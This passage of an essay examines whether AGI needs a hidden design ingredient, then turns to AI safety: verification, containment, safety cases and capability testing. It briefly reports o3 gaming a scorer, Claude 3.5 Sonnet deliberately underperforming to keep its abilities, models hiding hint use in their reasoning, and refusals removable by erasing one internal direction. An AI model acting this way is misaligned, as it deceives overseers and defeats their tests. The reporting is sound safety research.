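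In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions of units. Such a jump can happen only in a company that was strangely careless about profit.

Yudkowsky answered that the chimpanzee case is informative whatever evolution was selecting for. Brains that evolved to chip flint axes and outwit other people can also design nuclear power plants. So for some possible minds, a small change to the design adds a great deal of generality. The reply about selection may explain why evolution took so long to reach such a mind, but such minds are possible either way.

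This is a fair point, but Yudkowsky also assumes that the change was small. He reasons that natural selection adds genes slowly, so only a few can separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. About 35 million single-letter differences separate the human and chimpanzee genomes. Most of them probably do nothing, but thousands could still be small improvements.

Hanson explains the gap differently. In his view the human advantage was culture, the ability to accumulate discoveries over generations, and culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes research that makes this more precise. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the average number of attempts up to and including the first failure is:

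length of chain = 1/(1 − p)

At p = 0.90 the chain lasts ten attempts, at 0.95 it lasts twenty, and at 0.99 it lasts a hundred. So if members of a species gradually become better at copying, their culture will suddenly become much more durable. This is a usefulness threshold, and it requires no new part of the brain or single great change.

We can't use the chimpanzee case to choose between these explanations, because a secret sauce, a usefulness threshold and a rapid series of small gains could all have produced the same fossils. The case fits a missing gear less well. Yudkowsky himself noted that the last change in an evolutionary history can't literally be a gear that an otherwise finished machine needs in order to work, because every ancestor was a working animal. Alexander was persuaded that the comparison deserves little weight, and that seems right.

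### Whether builders would overlook it

The reply in *Takeoff speeds* relies on AI developers noticing simple improvements that evolution missed. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* questions whether they reliably will. After *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert on the limits of simple neural networks, much of the field dismissed an approach that later became the basis of nearly all advanced AI. Developers also leave most of the design to an automatic search, which they may have to aim at easily measured tasks instead of the abilities they want, so they could miss simple improvements for the same reason evolution did.

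*Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives only a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple yet powerful change to their AIs. This is a rough personal estimate, but it's more cautious than assuming that competition will lead people to find every such change.

A hidden ingredient is a harder case for Christiano than an overlooked idea such as neural networks. Developers who want useful systems will keep whatever makes a system more useful in their tests, so they should find an ingredient that helps a little from the start. But the argument from the tidied-up copy requires an ingredient that helps only once several other mechanisms are in place. Until then, neither developers nor an automatic search gets any reward for keeping it, and commercial pressure makes people search harder without giving them a better idea of where to look.

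Christiano also argues that it's usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first. Yudkowsky grants that precursors nearly always exist but denies that they must be nearly as good. He says an AI with 19 of the 20 insights behind a later AI needn't have 95 per cent of the later AI's ability.

One of his examples is the nuclear pile, in which each neutron can release others. Two nearly identical piles can behave very differently. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, only about 0.005 per cent of the original number remain after 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start after the same number of generations.

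Yudkowsky used the example of the nuclear pile to describe an AI that improves itself, and it suits that case because the output of each generation becomes the input of the next. It is less relevant to a system that people build, test and then replace. A nearly complete design for such a system produces a nearly worthless result only if its parts depend strongly on one another, and the example gives no reason to think that the parts of a mind do.

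### How often other technologies jump

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by the research project AI Impacts, measures a jump in progress by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Jumps of more than ten years appear to be rare. The review considers eleven reasons why AGI might be an exception and finds none convincing, though it calls the matter an open question.

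AI Impacts briefly addresses the secret sauce, arguing that even if intelligence rests on one simple algorithm, the many simple things people have already invented seldom caused jumps. It would change its mind if intelligence proved unusually simple even among simple inventions, and if very simple inventions turned out to cause jumps.

The review answers the idea of a usefulness threshold with an example. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second is worth a hundred times as much as one that fires at just under. Manufacturers will then pay almost a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. When they succeed, bullet speed may jump, but value for money will not, because the new gun is so expensive. If this is right, a threshold that everybody can foresee should attract enough investment to make crossing it much less surprising. But the argument doesn't apply when nobody knows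 where the threshold is, which is the situation of builders who are missing a hidden ingredient.

In 2020 AI Impacts reported a larger search of 38 technological trends, which found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. One was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which took about 16 hours when the fastest ships needed more than four days. Aeroplanes had been faster than ships for years, but until then none could fly far enough. The ten events show that such jumps happen, but not how common they are, because the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them.

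### General systems against specialists

Goertzel and Wigmore's hypothesis of tricky cognitive synergy includes the assumption that, on any given task, some much simpler program will easily beat an unfinished general system. We can now compare this assumption with experience.

In 2020 this still looked plausible for many language tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-3 a few examples of each task in SuperGLUE, a collection of reading and reasoning problems, and it scored 71.8, compared with 89 for the best system trained for SuperGLUE. On trivia questions, however, GPT-3 got 71.2 per cent right, slightly more than a leading specialised system. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had beaten systems with task-specific training on six of seven academic tests.

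Mathematics provides a sharper comparison. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. They solved four of the six problems, but people first had to translate them into a formal language, and one solution took three days. A year later, a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, solved five of six problems as ordinarily worded, within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours.

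Specialized programs still beat general ones in some fields. OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament between language models in August 2025, but Magnus Carlsen estimated its rating at about 1,200, which is an amateur's level. The best chess programs are rated above 3,500 and can run on a phone. So the assumption holds for chess, but not for tasks in general.

A defender could say that these models aren't unfinished AGIs in Goertzel and Wigmore's sense, since nobody designed them as a set of cooperating components. This reply protects the argument about systems like OpenCog, but it also means that a builder can avoid the long period of poor results by choosing another kind of system. Goertzel and Wigmore gave no reason to think this was possible.

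People who work with these systems also supply abilities the systems lack. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that an AI can therefore be valuable without being good at every part of a job, whereas an animal in the wild has to be good at everything it needs to do. For example, a language model that forgets yesterday's conversation is still useful to a programmer who remembers it. Commercial success is therefore weak evidence that no component is missing.

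### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, listed tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability *emergent* if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Arithmetic with several digits was a typical case. This looked like evidence that models gain some last missing part at a certain size.

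Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford offered a simpler explanation in 2023. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. A test that accepts only the complete answer gives it a score of p^10:

| Accuracy on each digit | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
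| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily, but its test score barely rises until late. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two measures, one of which requires an exact match. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how many characters were wrong, the improvement looked gradual. They also made image-recognising networks appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a harsh enough measure.

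The jump is still real for someone who needs the whole answer. An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so a model that starts getting every digit right has become useful to them, even though nothing abrupt happened inside it. But the result undermines the inference from a sudden rise in scores to a hidden design ingredient.

In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI compared models by their training loss instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, after which performance improved, even when they used a measure that gives partial credit. So harsh scoring explains many emergent abilities but probably not all of them. Both sides agree that the loss falls smoothly with scale, and neither has shown that an ability appeared because a model gained one particular part.

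### A steady index and a steep test

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many tests into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who took different papers. It gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a steepness a, then chooses values that best reproduce the known results:

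predicted score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50 per cent. Very hard and very easy tests can then contribute to the same scale.

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 125.8 and o1, released in December 2024, a score of 142.3. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, gives OpenAI's newest flagship model 167. The best score has risen by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. The 17-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, over about 13 months, continues that trend.

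This is the best evidence for many small gains, or at least for frequent ones. If developers had found a missing ingredient between 2024 and 2026, and it had improved most abilities at once, the index should have jumped. But an index that combines many tests will hide a jump in a few of them, and it can't measure an ability that none of its tests require. The faster growth after April 2024 may also be partly due to one idea, training models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, which OpenAI introduced to the public with o1.

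ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, shows a very different pattern. It places an AI in simple games, where it has to work out the rules and the aim by playing. People can solve every game. When the test was released, the best score by any leading model was 0.5 per cent, according to the foundation's paper on the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*.

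In September, GPT-6 Astra received two different scores on the same day because it was tested with two different *harnesses*. A harness is the software that shows a model each screen, records what has happened and passes on the model's moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation published both figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and treats the lower one as the fair comparison with other models. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test, and the foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

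The score rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in less than six months, which resembles the jump Goertzel predicted for a test of varied and unfamiliar tasks, but the capabilities index recorded ordinary progress over the same period. Harsh scoring or a usefulness threshold could explain the difference, since a player who almost works out the rules may still lose. Companies may also have trained their models to explore unfamiliar games once the test became known. Neither result shows that anyone found a hidden design ingredient.

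The gap between Astra's two scores is closer to a missing gear, because the model was the same and only the surrounding software changed. But it's a mild case, since Astra still scored over 60 per cent without the extra software, rather than almost nothing. The missing part was also easy to think of, because it's common knowledge that players do better when they keep good notes, so Loosemore's builder would have had no trouble including it.

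### Where the improvements came from

Progress in AI comes partly from larger computers and partly from better methods, which let developers get the same result with less computation. Earlier research estimated that better methods reduced the computation needed to train a language model by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues asked which methods were responsible.

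They first removed important innovations from small models, one at a time. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold saving. Others described in published research added less than another factor of ten, so the total saving was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found that the discrepancy arose mainly because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, grows with the amount of computation. Most other innovations they tested gave about the same saving at every size. When they extended the measured trends to the largest models, they could explain a 6,930-fold saving, most of it from the change from the LSTM to the transformer.

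Suppose a new design halves the cost of training a small model, and its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in computation. After a millionfold increase, the design reduces the cost by a factor of 128. Someone who tested it only on the small model would have thought it a modest improvement.

This counts against the claim that progress came mostly from many small gains, at least for training efficiency, where one architecture mattered far more than dozens of refinements. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as the result of hundreds of small improvements over earlier models. Those were improvements to a transformer, so both accounts can be true.

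The transformer didn't cause a sudden jump in general ability when Google researchers introduced it in 2017, because nobody was yet using enough computation to show its full advantage. If nobody had discovered it until 2025, the first company to try it on a modern supercomputer might have leapt far ahead of everyone else. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* had raised this possibility in general terms. When an insight and computing power multiply each other's value, finding the insight later produces a larger jump.

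This also gives Loosemore some support. A builder who drops a mechanism because it barely helps a small prototype could lose most of what a large system would have gained from it. But the figure of 6,930 depends on a long extrapolation to the largest models. The study also measures how much computation a network needs to learn to predict text, so it can't show how much of general intelligence came from the transformer.

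### What current models may still lack

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* in the magazine Alliancy. He wants systems that use video and other sensory data to learn how the world behaves, and then use this knowledge to plan. They would predict an abstract summary of what happens next rather than every pixel. This is a secret-sauce claim because it calls for a different kind of architecture and training.

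The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since before his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that neural networks need explicit mechanisms for rules and variables. In September 2026, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* that he disagreed with calling GPT-6 Astra AGI.

Another common candidate is *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. A language model can take notes and read them later, but its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues applied their definition of AGI to GPT-5, which scored a little under 60 per cent overall and zero for storing long-term memories.

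The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained the problem in a 2025 essay by imagining a music teacher who lets each student attempt the saxophone once. The student leaves after the first mistake, and the next one reads notes on what went wrong and then tries to play. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes were. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also cited the lack of continual learning when he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away.

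Claims that language models lack something essential have often failed when critics tied them to a specific example. In January 2022 LeCun said that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would therefore not learn it. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. This shows how hard it is to infer from a model's current failures that it lacks some mechanism, though it doesn't refute his broader claim.

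Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is also relevant to continual learning. If software that manages a model's notes can raise its score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, then notes can replace a lot of learning, at least over the length of a game. But learning a profession takes years, and we can't tell from a game whether notes would be enough for that.

Researchers could test the claim that continual learning in the weights is a missing ingredient by giving a system with fixed weights and good notes an unfamiliar job for several months, alongside new human employees. If the system improved as much as the employees did, the claim would be wrong. If it stopped improving after a few weeks, regardless of the model's size or the quality of its notes, the claim would be much stronger. Researchers could then let the weights change during the job, keep everything else the same, and see whether the improvement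 resumed.

A similar comparison could test LeCun's proposal. He would have strong evidence for it if a system trained mainly on video, with no more computation than the leading language models use, learned unfamiliar practical tasks much faster than they do. A language model that planned and acted competently in unfamiliar physical surroundings without the kind of architecture he recommends would be evidence against it.

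None of these candidates is a hidden ingredient yet, because their supporters can say what each is for. But most are missing abilities rather than mechanisms that would provide them. If Loosemore is right, the obvious ways of adding continual learning will work in small trials and fail in complete systems, and the version that finally succeeds will contain something its designers kept only because removing it made the system worse. If instead a mechanism designed for continual learning works at full scale with ordinary adjustment, continual learning will have been a missing part that designers could find by looking for it.

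## What the argument would mean for AI safety

If designers can't predict what a mind will do from the rules of its parts, they will also struggle to guarantee that it will behave well. Loosemore drew this conclusion on SL4 in 2005. When he reprinted his posts in August 2006, he again told Yudkowsky's supporters that if working AGI systems are complex, looking for an absolute guarantee of their friendliness is a waste of time. He left open the possibility of other, weaker signs that an AGI was friendly.

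### Whether complexity rules out proof

Loosemore can draw this conclusion from the global-local disconnect only if guaranteeing a system's good behaviour requires deriving its behaviour as a whole, which in general it doesn't.

Conway's Game of Life is a counterexample, because we can prove a limit on how far a pattern will spread even when we can't predict the pattern without playing the game out. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, so a pattern can spread by at most one square per tick in each direction. The R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, starts inside a three-by-three box. After t ticks it must therefore lie inside a box with sides of 3 + 2t squares, which is 203 squares after 100 ticks.

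Proofs of this kind use an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that no single step can make false. The question for AI is whether good behaviour, or enough of it, can be expressed as an invariant.

In September 2005 Michael Wilson wrote that he only needed to show that an AGI's goals would stay within a certain region, not predict what it would do or think. He accepted any amount of complexity within that region. He hoped to achieve this by restricting how components can interact, so that any combination of rational components is itself rational. He was working on a demonstration but had none to show. If the task proved impossible, he said, developers should perhaps fall back on the best probabilistic methods, or first find ways to make people more intelligent.

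The Singularity Institute, whose position Wilson was explaining, illustrated the idea with Deep Blue. Nobody could guarantee that the program would beat Garry Kasparov, but people might be able to guarantee what it was trying to do.

Deep Blue is an easy case because its programmers wrote down what counts as a good position. In a large language model, or in the kind of mind Loosemore wanted to build, any goals are a pattern in the activity of the whole system. Proving something about those goals is therefore hard for the same reason as proving something about behaviour, because the proof has to get from the parts to the whole. Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala raised a similar difficulty in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. They wrote that the few AGI designs available for inspection, such as OpenCog, were big, messy systems whose processes might combine in unexpected ways, and that they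 had human-like drives instead of one supreme goal.

So Loosemore's conclusion is wrong about properties that follow from a part the designer controls. It may still be right about benevolence.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious current attempt to prove AI systems safe is named after *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It requires three components. A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines what must remain true, and a *verifier* shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier can provide a full proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

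Suppose a neural network controls an insulin pump, and the pump's valve can't release more than two units an hour. Engineers can prove, without understanding the network, that the patient will never receive more than 48 units in a day. But 48 units could kill a small child, so to prove that the pump is safe, they also need a model of the patient.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that the world model needn't be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification. An incomplete model works well for limits on doses, speeds or temperatures. But a specification that forbids an AI to manipulate voters would need a model of voters, and societies are among the standard examples of complex systems. In that case, the difficulty of predicting the whole from its parts arises in the world model instead of the AI.

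Andrew Dickson made a related criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argued that a proof is about symbols, and that how well it applies to the physical world depends on models and measurements that are often far too poor to support a strong guarantee. Yu (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of research on AI systems that plan with world models. Even a model that predicts accurately can still be unsafe to act on, because errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

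*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises a more fundamental objection. It argues that no finite verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases become complex enough. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. The argument resembles Loosemore's claim but is supported by a theorem. It has a similar gap, because a verifier that can't certify every safe system may still certify some, and a cautious developer can refuse to run the rest. The developer would then reject some safe systems, possibly including all the most capable ones.

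*Containment Verification* (2026) avoids the problem by verifying the software boundary that the AI's actions must pass through, rather than the AI itself, so the guarantee holds whatever the AI's goals are. The demonstration used PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents, whose interface allows four kinds of action.

The guarantee assumes that nothing bypasses the boundary, and it applies to a mathematical model of the software rather than the running code. The paper also describes how a proof can pass every check while the actions that matter go unmonitored, because the statement proved was trivially true. The guarantee doesn't cover truthfulness, deception or manipulation, since these depend on what the AI's words mean. This exclusion matters a great deal because an AI that can only send messages can still persuade a person to act for it.

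### Safety cases

Developers of the leading models have mostly relied on safety cases, which are weaker than proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aerospace, nuclear and car industries have long used safety cases.

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a safety argument based on inability. They built five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of how well it understands its own situation. A model that fails these tests, they argued, almost certainly can't do severe harm by pretending to cooperate while pursuing its own aims. None of the models they tested did well enough to cause concern. That October, Anthropic published a similar argument about Claude Opus 4, and judged the risk that the model would contribute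 to a catastrophe through sabotage to be very low but not completely negligible.

Both arguments rely on observing a finished model instead of deriving its behaviour from its design, so Loosemore could accept them as the "other indications" he allowed for. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that the traditional method fits AI badly because the abilities of these systems emerge unpredictably from simple training objectives, and the risks change when someone fine-tunes a model or connects it to new software. The paper therefore offers reusable templates of claims, arguments and evidence that developers can revise as a system changes.

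*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also calls for rebuilding the method, and works through a case about models that only appear to share their developers' aims and could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Where a model is used also matters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models the company has released. When the risk is that models will circumvent oversight, it also covers, in some cases, models the company uses only internally.

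A safety argument that relies on a model being unable to cause harm no longer holds once the model becomes able to cause it. After that, developers have to rely on containment or on the model's motives.

### Many weak constraints

In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (2005), Loosemore described an AGI as an intelligence with a separate underlying motivational system that determines what the intelligence feels compelled to do. He developed the idea most fully in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014).

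The nanny of the title is an imaginary AI whose programmers tell it to maximise human pleasure, and which decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore says such stories assume a machine that has explicitly stated goals, calculates a number for how good each outcome is, and treats its own conclusions as beyond question. He argues that an intelligent machine would know its reasoning can go wrong, and would see its programmers' protests as evidence that it had. He thinks a machine that ignored such evidence would make so many other mistakes that it would never become dangerous.

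His alternative is *swarm relaxation*, a design that, like his own framework, works mainly by constraint relaxation. Many weak constraints shape the machine's motives as well as its thoughts, so it has no single statement of its goal to misread.

In *Safety of human-like motivation systems* (2011), Loosemore argued that an AGI of this kind that started out with empathy for people could develop only new ideas consistent with that empathy, and would preserve it if it redesigned itself. He said a cosmic ray striking its motivation module would be about as likely to make it violent as one striking a person would be to give them a working third arm. He considered humans less reliable because evolution also gave us selfishness and aggression, which a builder could leave out of an AGI.

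That last step conflicts with his warning about the tidied-up copy. Anyone who removes the unpleasant motives from a working system assumes that the rest don't depend on them. Loosemore argues that nobody can assume this about the mechanisms of thought, and he gives no reason why motives should be different.

The main objection is that an AI can understand what people want without sharing that goal. A reader illustrated this in a comment on the 2015 version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise benevolence as defined by code called B001, but the definition they really want is B002. A clever enough AI will notice the mistake, but nothing in B001 gives it a reason to switch. Loosemore replied that the reader was only repeating the position his essay had demolished.

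This reply is inadequate because a machine that doubts its own reasoning may reconsider whether the drip will produce pleasure, but further evidence can't show its goal to be false. There is also some experimental evidence. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on a programming task by finding the answer the task's scoring program had already calculated. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour followed the user's intentions, its answer was no all ten times. o3 is a neural network, which is much closer to swarm relaxation than to the rigid logical machine Loosemore blamed, so avoiding explicit goals doesn't remove the problem.

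His claim about stability also depends on the constraints failing independently. Suppose each constraint is wrong in 10 per cent of unfamiliar situations, and the AI acts badly when most of them are wrong at once. With 11 independent constraints, this happens about three times in 10,000. With 101, it happens about once in 10^24. But if some flaw in the AI's upbringing makes all of them wrong in 1 per cent of situations, the AI will act badly at least that often, however many constraints it has.

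Real networks can have weak points of this kind. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal of harmful requests in 13 chat models depended on a single direction in each model's hidden state, meaning one fixed pattern across its numbers. When they erased the pattern, the models largely stopped refusing. An important part of the models' safe behavior had a single point of failure, even though training had spread their knowledge over billions of weights.

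Loosemore accepted in the discussion of his essay that a weak-constraint system cannot come with a mathematical guarantee, even if it is extremely reliable. Developers would have to test it to learn how reliable it was.

### How much notice tests would give

Tests help only if a dangerous ability shows up in them before it can do damage. Goertzel's prediction of a jump suggests that it might not. Suppose a developer adds one of ten components each year, and the complete system is dangerous. An alarm goes off when performance reaches a chosen level. The table shows how much warning the alarm would give under three invented rules.

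| Alarm level | Contributions add up | Each missing component leaves a tenth | Almost nothing works until the last component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of full performance | 5 years | none | none |
| 10% | 9 years | 1 year | none |
| 0.1% | 9 years | 3 years | none |

In the middle case, a more sensitive test gives earlier warning. The last column is the only case in which no performance test gives warning, and it requires the parts to depend on one another far more strongly than the evidence from brain injuries suggests.

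Even then, the developers would have some notice if they knew which components were missing, as Goertzel and Wigmore assumed they would. A company that has built nine parts of a ten-part plan can tell its regulator that one is left. If the missing ingredient is hidden, this warning is lost too, because developers might make a small correction to a disappointing system without knowing it was the last one needed. So the conclusion that AGI could arrive without notice needs both claims, that an incomplete system does almost nothing and that nobody can recognise what it lacks.

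If abilities build up gradually, as the broad record of AI progress suggests, tests can give useful warning of a dangerous ability, provided that they cover that ability and each new model improves by less than the safety margin. Testers must also run the model with software as good as its eventual users will have. This is hard when changing that software, called the harness, can by itself raise a score substantially, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

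Tests of a model's abilities also depend on the model doing its best. In December 2024 Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did worse on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. Even slow progress gives little protection if a model can hide its abilities from testers.

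Loosemore's plan for testing is open to his own objections. In a post that Wilson answered in October 2005, Loosemore proposed building small cognitive systems with different motivations, letting them interact in simple virtual worlds, and watching for signs of breakdown. Wilson called this "ridiculously unsafe" because he thought trial and error with an AGI's motives would probably get everyone killed. That seems exaggerated for small systems in a simulation. The bigger problem is that Loosemore later argued that the success of sheltered, narrow systems is no guide to how a complete mind would work. If he was right, the good behavior of small prototypes is also a poor guide to a complete mind's motives.

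### Building from parts that people understand

Another response to the difficulty of proving or testing a mind is to build it only from parts people understand. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company in London, proposed this in February 2023 in *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal*.

Leahy and Alfour wanted systems to be good at chess for the same reasons that people are. They used "magic" to mean abilities that come out of a trained network without anyone knowing how. They wanted to reduce this magic, whereas developers usually add more of it to make AI more capable. A cognitive emulation would reason in steps that a person could follow, and its builders could predict and limit what each component can do. People would then have a good idea of how the system might fail, because they have long experience of how people fail. Leahy and Alfour offered this as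 a way to make bounded systems safe, not as a solution for AI far beyond human ability.

The proposed emulation would copy the logic of human thought rather than simulate neurons. It could carry out each function in any way, as long as its description of the function stayed accurate and the function's inner workings didn't affect the rest of the system.

If the hidden-ingredient argument is right, cognitive emulation would run into trouble because it makes a tidied-up copy of human thought. Thompson's evolved circuit depended on unintended physical interactions between its components, which a description of its logic would have left out. If human thought also depends on unintended interactions of some kind, a cognitive emulation could reason correctly in every step its designers specified and still be much less capable than a person.

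Leahy and Alfour's proposal contains a partial answer. They accepted that many useful functions would need some magic, and asked builders to use as little as possible and keep track of where it is. A team that followed this advice could replace one opaque component at a time with a legible one and measure how much capability was lost. This would show the team which component contained the hidden ingredient, though not how the ingredient worked. But if the opaque components ended up doing most of the reasoning, the legible structure around them would explain little.

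Chess gives some idea of how much performance a program loses by being legible. Until 2020, Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluated positions mainly with handwritten rules. Its developers then added a small neural network to evaluate positions. In matches against the old version, the new one won about ten times as many pairs of games as it lost, and in 2024 the developers deleted the handwritten rules. The legible version was weaker, as Loosemore would expect, but it already played far better than any human.

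The penalty was larger in a test on language models. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that people could trace how the models performed simple tasks. They estimated that these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. That expense would be a severe handicap for a company with competitors, but the models still worked, unlike the tidied-up copy, which failed almost completely.

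In December 2024, Conjecture published a roadmap that kept its earlier aim but described it as cognitive software, in which programmers would specify how an AI reasons instead of leaving this to training. Conjecture has not published a comparison of a complete cognitive emulation with the leading models, so the prediction that such a system would perform worse remains untested.

Most developers have instead trained opaque networks to write out their reasoning before they answer. The text looks like the legible thinking that Leahy and Alfour wanted, but it can be misleading. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined the cases in which a model had used the hint to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases.
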